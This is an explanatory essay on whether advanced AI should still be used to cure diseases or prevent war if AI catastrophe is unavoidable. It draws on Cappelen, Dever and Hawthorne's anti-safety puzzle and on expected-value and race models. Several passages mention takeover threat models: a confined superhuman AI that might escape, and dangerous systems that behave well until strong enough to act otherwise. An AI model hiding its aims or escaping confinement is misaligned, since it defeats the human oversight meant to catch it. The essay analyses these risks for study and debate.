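# If AI catastrophe cannot be avoided, should we still use advanced AI to prevent disease and nuclear war first?

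## The argument and where it comes from

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have held. Most work on the subject aims to prevent one. Anyone who thinks prevention has become impossible must instead decide what to do with AI in the time that remains. For example, a person might be sure that AI will end humanity in about fifteen years, whatever anyone does, when a developer offers an AI system that would cure a major disease now. If this person is right, refusing the system would save nobody from the catastrophe, and many patients would die of the disease in the meantime.

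A cure of this kind is an intermediate benefit, meaning good that advanced AI does before an expected catastrophe. Preventing a nuclear war would be another. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) could devise cures for all diseases and help governments avoid war. Those hopes depend on AI turning out well. The person in the example can count only on what AI delivers before it turns out badly, which may be much less.

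Few people are certain that AI catastrophe cannot be avoided. Researchers call their estimate of its probability "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The same article puts AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate at at least 99 percent. The odds that alarmed the public in September 2026 were mostly lower. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported figures of 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Even a very high estimate may be conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who in Bostrom's description regard its arrival as almost certain doom, call for a worldwide ban on building it and think that governments could still prevent it from being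 built.

The date of the catastrophe and the point of no return both matter in the example. The point of no return is the time after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and it may come years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who plan around AI should care about the earlier date. In one case Kokotajlo describes, developers have a superhuman AI that they still keep confined. Nobody knows how to align it, which means giving it goals compatible with human ones, and rivals will soon build and release their own. The AI may need years to take over the world, but the outcome no longer depends on anything people do. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence over the future gradually, in which case the point of no return is a period of several years.

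After the point of no return, the world is on a doomed trajectory, meaning that a catastrophe will follow whatever anyone does. The argument about cures concerns the time between that point and the catastrophe. Suppose the point of no return comes in 2028 and the catastrophe in 2041. Giving up a cure by turning down the AI system in 2027 might still help avert the catastrophe, but doing so in 2030 could not. Much therefore depends on whether anyone could know that the point had passed, which is itself a hard problem.

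### The climber who asks for chalk

The reasoning about doomed trajectories appears in *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024), a philosophy paper which argues that measures to make AI safer may do harm if they only delay an inevitable failure until AI is more powerful. A journal version followed in *Philosophical Studies* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025). The three philosophers present this anti-safety argument as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong. A reader has to find the faulty premise or accept the conclusion.

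They begin with an onlooker who is certain that a rock climber cannot finish her climb. When the climber is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and get her higher but would not stop her from falling. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from further up could kill her. So although chalk is a safety device, it would be wrong to give it to her. They then describe an AI system that keeps growing more powerful and is certain to fail at some point. A safety measure postpones the first failure until the system can do more damage, and so makes things worse.

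This simple form of the argument requires certainty at every step, and Cappelen and colleagues soon relax it by using expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues imagine pillows and spikes scattered under the climber. With invented numbers, a low fall might do 10 units of harm on spikes and none on pillows, and a high fall 100 units on spikes and 2 on pillows, with spikes and pillows equally likely in both cases. A high fall onto pillows then does less harm than a low fall onto spikes, but the expected harm is 51 units for the high fall and 5 for the low one. An onlooker who has to decide before the fall can go only by the expected figures.

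The relaxed version has four premises, each with a climbing form and an AI form.

| Premise | Climber | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | She is sure to fall. | A safety failure is sure to occur. |
| Getting worse | A greater expected height at the first fall means a worse expected outcome for the world. | Greater expected power at the first failure means a worse expected outcome for the world. |
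| Comparison | Chalk raises the expected height of the first fall. | Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. |
| Common decency | Nobody should hand over chalk if they expect things to go worse with it than without it. | Nobody should adopt a safety measure if they expect things to go worse with it than without it. |

Anyone who accepts all four premises has to withhold both the chalk and the safety measure. The authors admit that some moral philosophers deny that the fourth premise holds in general, because a promise may bind a person even when keeping it makes things worse. They think it is a bit desperate to reject that premise to avoid the conclusion.

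A "failure" in the AI case is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. According to the paper, other definitions would also work, though the choice is delicate. This threshold is far below extinction, since 10,000 deaths would be about one in 800,000 of the people now alive. Someone can therefore accept the first premise, that AI will cause a disaster of that size sooner or later, and still expect humanity to survive. The anti-safety argument requires only certainty that such a failure will happen.

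The authors mention a limit to the second premise in a footnote. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. They think AI may be different because it is not clear that the damage has a maximum; an AI could torture people instead of killing them. But if extinction is the worst that can happen, the argument against safety fails once AI is powerful enough to cause it.

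The argument counts only against safety measures that let a dangerous technology grow. It does not count against sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, because that does not make the instruments more dangerous over time. One reader, replying to a forum post of the abstract by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, complained that they had overlooked the main proposal of people like Yudkowsky, which is to halt AI development. The complaint is partly fair. If a halt holds, the comparison premise is false, because an AI that nobody develops further does not become more powerful before it fails. But Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their argument, so a halt is compatible with their reasoning.

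### Optimism, Mitigation and Holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators accept that a failure will come but think people can limit the damage. Holists agree that safety measures make the first failure worse, but object to judging a whole course of events by its first failure.

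The authors raise the same difficulties for both Optimism and Mitigation. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a device that cuts the power, and they think there is a practical limit to how reliable any of these can become. Safety also requires precision, which can become disproportionately harder to achieve as the target shrinks. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye, for example, can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. By contrast, a powerful system can do great harm just by acting at random. Developers might use AI to strengthen the safeguards, but the authors argue that the danger would still sometimes outpace the protection, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

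These difficulties support belief in eventual failure better than belief in doom by a particular year, because small risks add up to near-certainty only over enough time. Two of the three authors, Cappelen and Hawthorne, later used the same points in *AI Survival Stories*, written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Looking ahead a few thousand years, they identify four things that could save humanity: scientific barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on developing it, AI whose goals keep it from destroying people, and human oversight good enough to catch and disable dangerous systems. Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so they multiply the chances of each failure, given that the earlier ones have happened. An optimist who gives each safeguard a 90 percent chance of working gets a p(doom) of 0.01 percent, while a pessimist who gives each a 5 percent chance gets about 81 percent. These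 are sample calculations, and neither reaches certainty. The doomed trajectory is an assumption that Cappelen and his co-authors explore, not their forecast.

Holism comes in three forms. According to the first, a serious early failure teaches lessons that a mild one would not, and those lessons prevent later disasters. The paper replies that if chalk makes one climb worse, the same reasoning applies to every later climb. According to the second, which the paper calls net-positive-impact Holism, the good that AI does outweighs even a final catastrophe. A footnote suggests that AI might save people from horrific illnesses and nuclear disasters before the end, and help to fight off alien invasions. The paper calls this weighing of good against catastrophe highly speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

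The third form is the point-of-no-return reply. Its defenders say that if AI catastrophe will happen anyway, people should prevent the lesser disasters that would come before it.

The case of the offered cure combines the second form with the third. Its benefits come from the footnote on illness and nuclear disaster, and its certainty about the ending comes from the point-of-no-return reply. This makes it easier to defend than net-positive-impact Holism, which requires holding that cures and scientific discoveries are worth more than the survival of humanity. Someone who accepts the cure on a doomed trajectory doesn't claim this, because humanity fails to survive either way. The example also differs from the paper, where people prevent the lesser disasters by making AI safer, because it involves using AI against a disease that had nothing to do with AI. The argument has the same structure,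 but using AI more widely may affect the catastrophe in ways that making it safer does not.

### Granting doom and rejecting the conclusion

Let L be the harm of a lesser disaster that people can prevent, and D the harm of the final catastrophe that they cannot. The total harm is L + D if they do nothing and D if they act. Acting reduces the total by L, however large D is, because D appears in both totals. It does mean that the first disaster to strike is a worse one. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and a bystander who can save only the village. Nobody would let the village be destroyed to keep the first explosion small.

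A defender of the point-of-no-return reply can thus concede that AI will end humanity, which is more than the anti-safety argument requires, and still favour safety. The defender rejects the second premise by denying that a more powerful first failure makes for a worse world overall. Cappelen and colleagues present Holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but that label does not fit here, because the defender agrees that AI will be more powerful at its first failure if safety measures are in place.

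The subtraction works only if D is the same in both totals. This is called the independence condition, and it requires that taking the benefits not change the probability, date or severity of the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues object to this condition. They doubt both that the catastrophe is certain and that safety measures would leave its date unchanged.

A later argument shows how the condition could fail. In a scenario from *AI Survival Stories*, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody feels compelled to halt AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. Preventing the smaller disaster made the larger one more likely by removing a warning. *AI Survival Stories* concludes that safety advocates should prepare to use accidents to push for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*,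 doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for a distant and uncertain gain, and they point out that the warning accidents might never come. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in December 2025 that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. The dispute presupposes that a ban could still work. If catastrophe cannot be avoided, an accident would do harm without helping to prevent it.

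### Whose lives count

L is measured in life-years, and its size depends on whose lives are counted. A life-year is one year of life for one person. If a cure saves a million patients who then live until a catastrophe ten years away, it adds ten million life-years. Without the catastrophe, many of them would have gained several decades each.

Bostrom distinguishes two views of whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, and Bostrom's calculations include only people alive now. The impersonal view also counts people who may never exist, including all the generations that an existential catastrophe would prevent. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal one to later work.

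The two views usually lead to very different judgements about AI, but they nearly agree if catastrophe is unavoidable. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will live after it whichever option people choose, so the distant future doesn't affect the comparison. The views can still differ over children born between now and the end, whom Bostrom's calculations would leave out. If humanity has even a 1 percent chance of surviving, and the decision about the cure could affect that chance, every later generation counts again on the impersonal view. A slight change in the odds may then far outweigh ten million life-years.

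## The case for taking the benefits when the end is fixed

The point-of-no-return reply is most persuasive if nobody can change humanity's chances at all. The terrorist example shows why. In the example from Cappelen and colleagues, the village has 2,000 people, the town 30,000 and the city 400,000, and the bystander can save only the village.

| | Deaths in the first attack | Deaths in all attacks |
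|---|---|---|
| The bystander saves the village | 30,000 | 430,000 |
| The bystander does nothing | 2,000 | 432,000 |

Saving the village makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, so a bystander who wanted only to keep that attack small would do nothing. Doing nothing would help nobody, because the town loses 30,000 people either way. The bystander could even have a reason to blow up a farmhouse with ten people in it before the terrorist arrived, because the first disaster would then kill only ten.

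In the climbing example, it makes sense to look at the height of the first fall, because a climber who breaks a few bones at four feet has to stop and so avoids a higher fall. The attack on the village prevents nothing, because the terrorist goes on to the town. The size of the first disaster is a good guide to the total harm only if an early disaster prevents a later one, and on a doomed trajectory no early AI failure prevents the last one. Cappelen and colleagues agree that it would be a mistake to rank the bystander's options by the first attack.

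Another difference between the example and extinction is that the villagers outlive the terrorist's attacks, so saving them lowers the death toll by 2,000. If an AI catastrophe is unavoidable, patients whom AI cures will still die in it with everyone else, and the death toll will be the same as if they had died of their disease. They gain only time, so a defender of the reply has to show that a few more years are worth having.

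### Why a fixed loss cannot affect the choice

We can subtract the final catastrophe from a comparison of benefits, just as we can from a comparison of disasters. If a cure cannot affect the value of what happens from the catastrophe onwards, the choice to use it depends only on how it changes the value of what happens between now and then.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay about living with the expectation of an AI catastrophe within a decade or two, makes a similar point about money. Losing $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire is no reason to burn the remaining $1,000. That $1,000 still buys as much as it did before the fire, even though it looks trivial beside the loss.

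The person deciding doesn't need to know the date of the catastrophe. Suppose it is equally likely to come in five years or in fifteen, and a cure saves a million people who would all live until then. The cure adds either 5 million or 15 million life-years, or 10 million on average, as long as it doesn't change the odds of the two dates. The catastrophe doesn't need to be certain either. If humanity had a one-in-ten chance of survival and the cure could not change it, the case for the cure would be stronger, because some of the patients might live out full lives. Certainty helps the argument mainly because the cure cannot reduce a chance of survival that is already zero.

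### Where the two moral views agree

*The Paradox of Doom*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), helps explain why the person-affecting and impersonal views nearly agree on a doomed trajectory. In their model, a person may die in any period, either individually, with probability m, or along with all of humanity, with probability M. A selfish person treats the two risks alike and discounts the future at a rate of roughly m + M. A dynasty, which also cares about its descendants, subtracts the birth rate from this sum. If births just replace deaths, the dynasty's discount rate is M alone, because children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

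The person-affecting view resembles the selfish calculation added up over everyone now alive, while the impersonal view is closer to the dynasty's calculation. If the date of extinction is fixed, the two can differ only in how they count children born between now and then.

Those births would seldom reverse a decision. Suppose AI prevents a war that would have killed a million people ten years before the end. If they all live until the end, they gain ten million life-years. If they have 100,000 children, spread evenly over the decade, those children's lives add another 500,000 on the impersonal view. The disagreement would be greater over a cure for a disease of newborn babies, because most of the babies it would save do not exist yet.

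Growiec and Prettner also find that people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it. This does no harm if catastrophe is unavoidable, but it makes extinction more likely if prevention is still possible.

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related conclusion without assuming impatience. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has value v, and the risk of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1 percent, nearly a thousand. Thorstad infers that if existential risk is high, it may be better to spend money on people alive today than on reducing the risk or saving for later generations.

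As r approaches 1, the value of the future in this model approaches zero. A century that humanity does not survive counts as worth nothing, so the model leaves out the years between now and the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is unavoidable, those years are the only part of the future that people can still improve.

According to Thorstad, prevention could be enormously valuable despite a high risk today if we assume that humanity, having survived the present danger, will soon face very little risk. If the risk is 99 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every century after that, the future is worth about ten centuries by Thorstad's formula. If the risk this century is 100 percent, the future is worth nothing. The near-agreement between the two moral views therefore depends on doom being certain.

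If only the time before the catastrophe matters, this reasoning also supports mosquito nets and peace talks, which may do less than AI to bring the catastrophe closer. The case for using AI should therefore include only the benefits it adds to other ways of helping people.

### Accidents caused by AI, and diseases it might cure

In Cappelen and colleagues' version of the point-of-no-return reply, the lesser disasters are accidents that AI causes. For example, an AI system that runs a power grid might be about to fail and kill 20,000 people. Better testing or switching the system off could prevent this. People can often prevent AI accidents by using AI less, but to cure a disease with AI they have to use it, perhaps more widely or in a more powerful form than they otherwise would.

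Some protection against AI accidents hardly involves AI. If an AI system were going to infect someone with a potentially lethal virus tomorrow, Cappelen and colleagues would not object to developing an antiviral drug. They accept ordinary measures to limit damage unless these encourage faster development of more powerful AI. This concession separates saving people from advancing the technology. A cure that an existing AI system has already found is similar, since doctors can use it without running the system again.

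Preventing a nuclear war is more complicated than curing a disease, because the war might destroy the factories and data centres that AI developers depend on and so delay the catastrophe by years. In that case, preventing the war would save many people but also remove the delay. Any argument for allowing the war would have to weigh its victims against the time gained. Still, using AI to prevent a war may change the loss at the end, whereas using it to cure a rare disease would probably have little effect on that loss.

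Let B be the good that AI does before the catastrophe, C the value of the catastrophe itself, and F the value of the future that humanity would have had without AI. Defenders of Net-positive-impact Holism must show that B + C is greater than F, which may include thousands of years of human life. After the point of no return, F is no longer possible, and the choice is between B + C and C. The benefits are then worth taking if B is greater than zero, which is much easier to show.

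B could still be negative because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, a powerful AI could lengthen people's lives and also make those lives horrific. Any such harm before the catastrophe would count against the benefits, even if the ending were certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of existential risk and economic growth, finds it unclear whether transformative AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction from other causes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. A drug that has already passed its trials is a safer basis for the argument than the hope that AI will prevent war.

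According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the existential risk from misaligned AI appears to be several orders of magnitude greater than the other extinction risks that AI might reduce. Someone who can still prevent such AI from being built has good reason to weigh this heavily. If the AI catastrophe is unavoidable, this difference in risk doesn't affect the choice, because the catastrophe is part of C.

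### Using AI, keeping it running and building more of it

Someone who accepts the point-of-no-return reply still has to decide what it permits. It might justify using AI systems that already exist, running them for longer, or building stronger ones. If the catastrophe is certain, none of these can make it more probable, but they might make it happen sooner or make it worse. The independence condition is most plausible for using existing systems and least plausible for building stronger ones.

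A hospital that uses an existing AI system to choose treatments need not make that system any more capable. The most obvious way its use could still contribute to the catastrophe is through money. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up work on dangerous AI and bring the catastrophe forward. They are writing about safety measures, and they offer this only as one way the date could change. But a famous cure could also attract investors, and the fees the hospital pays may help fund the next system.

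A single hospital's use of AI would change the date of the catastrophe very little, if at all. But the benefit to its patients is also small on a world scale, while everyone alive would share the loss from an earlier catastrophe. If eight billion people each lost one second, the total would be about 250 life-years. The independence condition would be easiest to meet if the developer had stopped working on stronger systems, because the hospital's fees could not then speed up that work.

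Keeping a system running is similar if its developer leaves it unchanged. Another year of operation brings more benefits and more chances of an accident, both before the catastrophe. A halt to AI development could allow this, since people could keep using existing systems. In the anti-safety argument, though, the AI grows more powerful while it operates, so keeping it running has much the same effect as building a stronger one. Even an unchanged system could be dangerous to keep running. In Kokotajlo's example of a superhuman AI that its developers still confine, each extra month of operation might give it another chance to escape.

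Building stronger systems is the hardest of the three to defend, because such a system would probably cause the catastrophe that people fear. A developer might answer that rivals will build the dangerous system anyway. If so, one developer's restraint cannot prevent the catastrophe, but competing with those rivals could still make it happen sooner. A stronger system might also do something worse than kill everyone.

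In 2015 Sam Altman, who then headed the startup investor Y Combinator and later ran OpenAI, said that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build "great companies" first. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported the comment, and *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) described it as at least partly a joke. If the remark is taken seriously, the companies are the benefit that comes before the catastrophe, but some of them would be building the AI that causes it. Altman did not treat the catastrophe as fixed, and also said that if he were president he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

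The largest benefits may depend on stronger AI systems. Bostrom's hope of a cure for every disease rests on superintelligence, which many people also expect to cause the catastrophe. A hospital's use of an existing system is less likely to change the outcome, but its benefits would be much smaller.

### The comparison with a dying patient

People who expect doom sometimes compare humanity to a patient with a terminal illness. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* says that expecting doom is like having a loved one with a few years to live, except that everyone has the same condition. *Embracing Apocalypse*, an essay about the decline of civilization in general, proposes palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure the disease.

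A comparison with terminal illness supports part of the argument. If a woman with incurable cancer catches pneumonia, her doctor doesn't withhold antibiotics just because the cancer will kill her anyway. The antibiotics may give her another year with her family, and the certainty of her death doesn't make that year worthless. Anyone who would refuse all the benefits AI could bring before a catastrophe, merely because the catastrophe is unavoidable, should explain why the patient's case is different.

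One difference is that the antibiotics do not make the cancer grow, while AI might both relieve the suffering and cause the death. A better comparison would be a painkiller that makes the tumour grow faster. A patient could still reasonably choose it if the pain were bad enough and the lost time short, but she would be choosing only for herself. When one group of patients benefits from AI in a way that brings the catastrophe forward, everyone else loses time too, including people who received no treatment and never agreed to the exchange.

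Bostrom uses a different medical comparison, in which developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for advanced heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but it is worth considering because success would bring many more years of life. If catastrophe is certain, there is no chance of a cure, and the only reason to choose a treatment that hastens death is the relief it brings. Someone who defends building superintelligence because of the years that success would bring is no longer assuming that catastrophe is certain.

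Doctors can also base a prognosis on earlier patients with the same disease. Nobody has records of earlier civilizations that built superintelligence, so a judgement that humanity is terminally ill rests on argument and forecasts. A patient in palliative care who unexpectedly improves can sometimes return to treatment, but a civilization that has built more dangerous AI because it believed it was dying may be unable to undo the decision. Even *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* suggests a chance of perhaps 3 or 5 percent that superintelligence turns out well, and recommends that people keep trying to prevent the catastrophe.

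## The reply that doom is uncertain and could be brought nearer

The independence condition holds in the example of the three attacks, because the bystander knows that saving the village will not affect the town or the city. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could have this kind of knowledge about AI. They argue that the catastrophe is uncertain, and that even if it were certain, what people do now might make it come sooner.

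### Uncertainty and warning disasters

A superintelligence able to destroy humanity might not do so. According to Cappelen and colleagues, it might treat people as people treat ants, and concern itself with other parts of the universe or with other AIs. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they say that anyone who thinks it possible should be less than certain of doom.

This doubt alone barely weakens the case for taking the benefits, because a superintelligence's interest in humanity probably doesn't depend on whether hospitals used AI a few years earlier. The doubt matters because the odds of catastrophe might depend on other things people do. Cappelen and colleagues give an example.

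Suppose the village's destruction would alarm the town into protecting itself. In that case, a bystander who saves the village's 2,000 people deprives the town's 30,000 of a warning. Saving the village raises the expected number of deaths if the warning would have cut the chance of losing the town by more than about 7 percentage points. If the warning would also have protected the city, a cut of half a percentage point is enough. The authors say only that the calculation "becomes more delicate", not that the bystander should abandon the village.

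The point about warning disasters applies mainly to accidents that AI causes. A cure for cancer removes no warning about AI, because nobody would have blamed AI for the cancer. People would not learn much about AI from a nuclear war over a disputed border either, though they might from a war that an AI system started by mistake. Someone who wants AI only for its cures can therefore accept the point and keep most of the argument.

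### Whether small disasters lead to precautions

Deaths and accidents have led to restrictions on some technologies but not others. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues mention the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which made it harder to build nuclear reactors. They also mention air pollution, which kills roughly 7 million people a year, and cars, which kill more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor polluting devices in general. They suggest that an AI accident is most likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and a small change to the system would not have prevented it.

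Perhaps few accidents would meet these conditions. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people who profit from AI could present a small accident as a technical glitch they can fix, while an accident that nearly destroyed humanity might come too late to help. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they are strong enough to do otherwise, in which case there would be no warning.

Self-driving cars provide a rough test of whether small disasters make a technology safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared a measure of risk, based on incident reports, in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including three fatal crashes. The measure rose by 0.84 standard deviations after a death involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and fell by 0.68 after a fatal Uber crash in 2018, but neither change was statistically significant. Uber also suspended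 its tests in the month of the crash, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the death from that of the suspension. With so few crashes and such short periods, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The results give no reason to rely on small disasters to improve safety, but they don't rule out that some do.

Even a government that takes a warning seriously may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The first to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize V, and otherwise both rivals suffer a harm D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

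- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The harm D appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever the prize V is greater than I/π, the cost divided by the chance of safety. If the cost is 10 and the chance of safety is 50 percent, each rival will race for any prize above 20, whether the harm is 40 or 80. If a rival's deployment were not a concern, deploying would be worthwhile only for a prize above 60 when the harm is 40, or above 100 when it is 80.

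In this model, a disaster would not slow the rivals down if it only convinced them that failure would be worse than they had thought. It could even speed them up if each trusted its own safety work more than the other's. Suppose each gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 percent. If the harm from failure is 40, each will race for any prize above 12. If the harm is 80, a prize of 4 is enough, because each is more afraid of letting the other go first. A warning would work better if it showed that AI was less reliable than they had assumed. If both trusted each other's work as much as their own and lowered their estimate of the chance of safety from 50 to 25 percent, the smallest prize worth racing for would double from 20 to 40.

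These equations leave out any agreement between the rivals, which is what a warning disaster is supposed to produce. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, and argues that fear of losing control of AI already drives government policy. After experts raised the alarm in 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. None of this stopped companies from building stronger systems, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were issuing warnings. But the governments acted without waiting for a disaster. If expert warnings can produce a ban, there is less reason to think that preventing accidents makes a ban less likely.

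### An earlier date, and other harms on the way

Cappelen and colleagues then suppose that the catastrophe is certain. Even so, the money that AI attracts by seeming safe could bring it closer. Preventing an accident would then let the people it saved live a little longer, but it would also slightly hasten everyone's death.

They conclude only that it is unclear whether saving people along the way makes things better overall. They also concede that the effect of safety measures after a point of no return is complicated, and that assessing it requires weighing all the consequences together. This modest result means that a defender of the benefits has to do that calculation, but it doesn't settle the outcome.

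The authors' objection to the Net-Positive-Impact reply, which holds that AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe, doesn't depend on when the catastrophe happens. They argue that anyone who holds this view needs to be very confident about both how valuable the benefits are and how bad the catastrophe would be. They add that an AI pursuing a narrow objective could do terrible damage even if its makers meant well.

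### How small an effect would cancel the benefits

Invented figures can illustrate how strong these objections are. Suppose the world has 8.2 billion people, an AI catastrophe will kill all of them in five years, and AI prevents 10 million deaths a year until then. AI would save 50 million people. Someone saved on the first day would gain five years and someone saved on the last day almost nothing, so the average gain would be 2.5 years and the total benefit 125 million life-years.

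If using AI in this way brings the catastrophe forward, everyone loses time. Preventing 10 million deaths a year for five years gains 125 million life-years, or about 5.6 days for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the catastrophe comes about 5.6 days early, that whole benefit is cancelled.

The probability of the catastrophe matters only if people might still avert it. If averting it would give each living person 35 more years, or 287 billion life-years in total, the benefit of 125 million life-years is about one 2,300th of that. So giving up this benefit is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.044 percentage points, for example from 90 percent to 89.95 percent. On the impersonal view, an even smaller reduction would be enough.

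Preventing a war can produce the same figures. If AI removed a 1 percent yearly risk of a war that would kill a billion people, it would prevent 10 million expected deaths a year. Over five years, that risk adds up to about 4.9 percent, so AI would save about 49 million people on average. Here, though, AI would most likely save nobody, because the war probably would not have happened anyway.

The same arithmetic strengthens the worry about AI's other harms. If AI removed the 1 percent risk of war but added a 1 percent yearly risk of an engineered pandemic that would kill as many people, the expected benefit would disappear, regardless of what we know about the final catastrophe.

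If the war would also delay the catastrophe, counting life-years can lead to the disturbing conclusion that we should let the war happen. A billion people who died 2.5 years early would lose 2.5 billion life-years, but a delay of a little over four months would give the 7.2 billion survivors the same total. This calculation leaves out the misery after a nuclear war and treats other people's extra time as making up for the victims' deaths. Many people would reject it for those reasons, and they should also hesitate to decide the case of the cure by total life-years alone.

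If AI prevents s deaths a year for T years and everyone saved lives until the catastrophe, they gain sT²/2 life-years in total. The gain is proportional to the number of deaths prevented each year and to the square of the time left, so doubling the time left quadruples it.

| Deaths prevented per year | Years until the catastrophe | Life-years gained | Earlier end that cancels the gain | Fall in probability that outweighs it |
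|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 | 125 million | 5.6 days | 0.044 points (1 in 2,300) |
| 1 million | 5 | 12.5 million | 13 hours | 0.0044 points (1 in 23,000) |
| 60 million | 5 | 750 million | 33 days | 0.26 points (1 in 380) |
| 10 million | 1 | 5 million | 5 hours | 0.0017 points (1 in 57,000) |
| 10 million | 20 | 2 billion | 89 days | 0.70 points (1 in 140) |

Sixty million deaths a year is roughly every death in the world. Even if AI prevented all of them for five years, more life-years would be lost than AI had saved if the end came five weeks early. The row for 20 years somewhat overstates the gain, since many of the people saved would die of something else in that time. It also uses the figure of 35 further years, although people alive now would have fewer years left by then. If that figure were 20, the fall in probability would have to be about 1.2 points.

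Nobody can measure a change of 0.044 percentage points in the probability of an AI catastrophe when estimates of that probability differ by tens of points. But widespread benefits from AI could plausibly have such an effect. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues note that the more the economy uses AI, the harder AI becomes to get rid of. If hospitals everywhere depended on AI, governments might be less willing to ban it. A ban that applied only to stronger systems would partly avoid this problem.

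### When the benefits still win

The 5.6 days is the expected change in the date of the catastrophe. A 10 percent chance of losing 56 days would cancel the gain just as a certain loss of 5.6 days would. If using AI is as likely to delay the catastrophe by a month as to bring it forward by a month, the expected change is zero, and there is no expected loss to offset the benefits. Cappelen and colleagues describe one way that using AI could bring the catastrophe forward, but they don't show that using AI makes the expected date earlier.

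Some uses of AI might delay catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* describes Mythos, a model that the AI developer Anthropic has used with partners to find and fix security vulnerabilities without releasing it widely. If a dangerous AI would need such vulnerabilities to spread, fixing them might delay it. A one-month delay would give 8.2 billion people a total of about 680 million life-years, over five times as much as preventing 10 million deaths a year for five years. If catastrophe is unavoidable, delaying it may therefore be the most valuable use of AI, even if the AI cures no one.

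Uncertainty about doom can also strengthen the case for the benefits. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in five years is 90 percent, and that the people AI saves would live another 35 years after that date if the catastrophe never came. Their expected gain rises from 125 million to 300 million life-years. To cancel that gain, the catastrophe would have to come about 15 days earlier or become about 0.1 percentage points more likely. The doubts that Cappelen and colleagues raise therefore make it possible for restraint to save humanity, but they also make each rescue worth more.

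Restraint may achieve very little when rivals carry on. In the race model, one country's decision to wait does not reduce the risk from the other's AI. A single hospital has even less influence, but it also saves fewer people, so its use of AI should be judged by its effect on the catastrophe per life saved. Twenty hospitals that each save a few people and speed up development by a few minutes do no better than one large programme with the same totals.

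### Whether safety or usefulness attracts the money

The claim that apparent safety brings the end closer depends on safety attracting money and on that money making AI develop faster. Anthropic is a good test of whether safety attracts money, because it presents itself as committed to safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, states that the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

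This reputation has not kept investors away. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup, at nearly $1 trillion. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion. But the company also sells products that businesses want, including a popular coding tool, so we cannot tell from its valuation alone whether its reputation or its products attracted the money.

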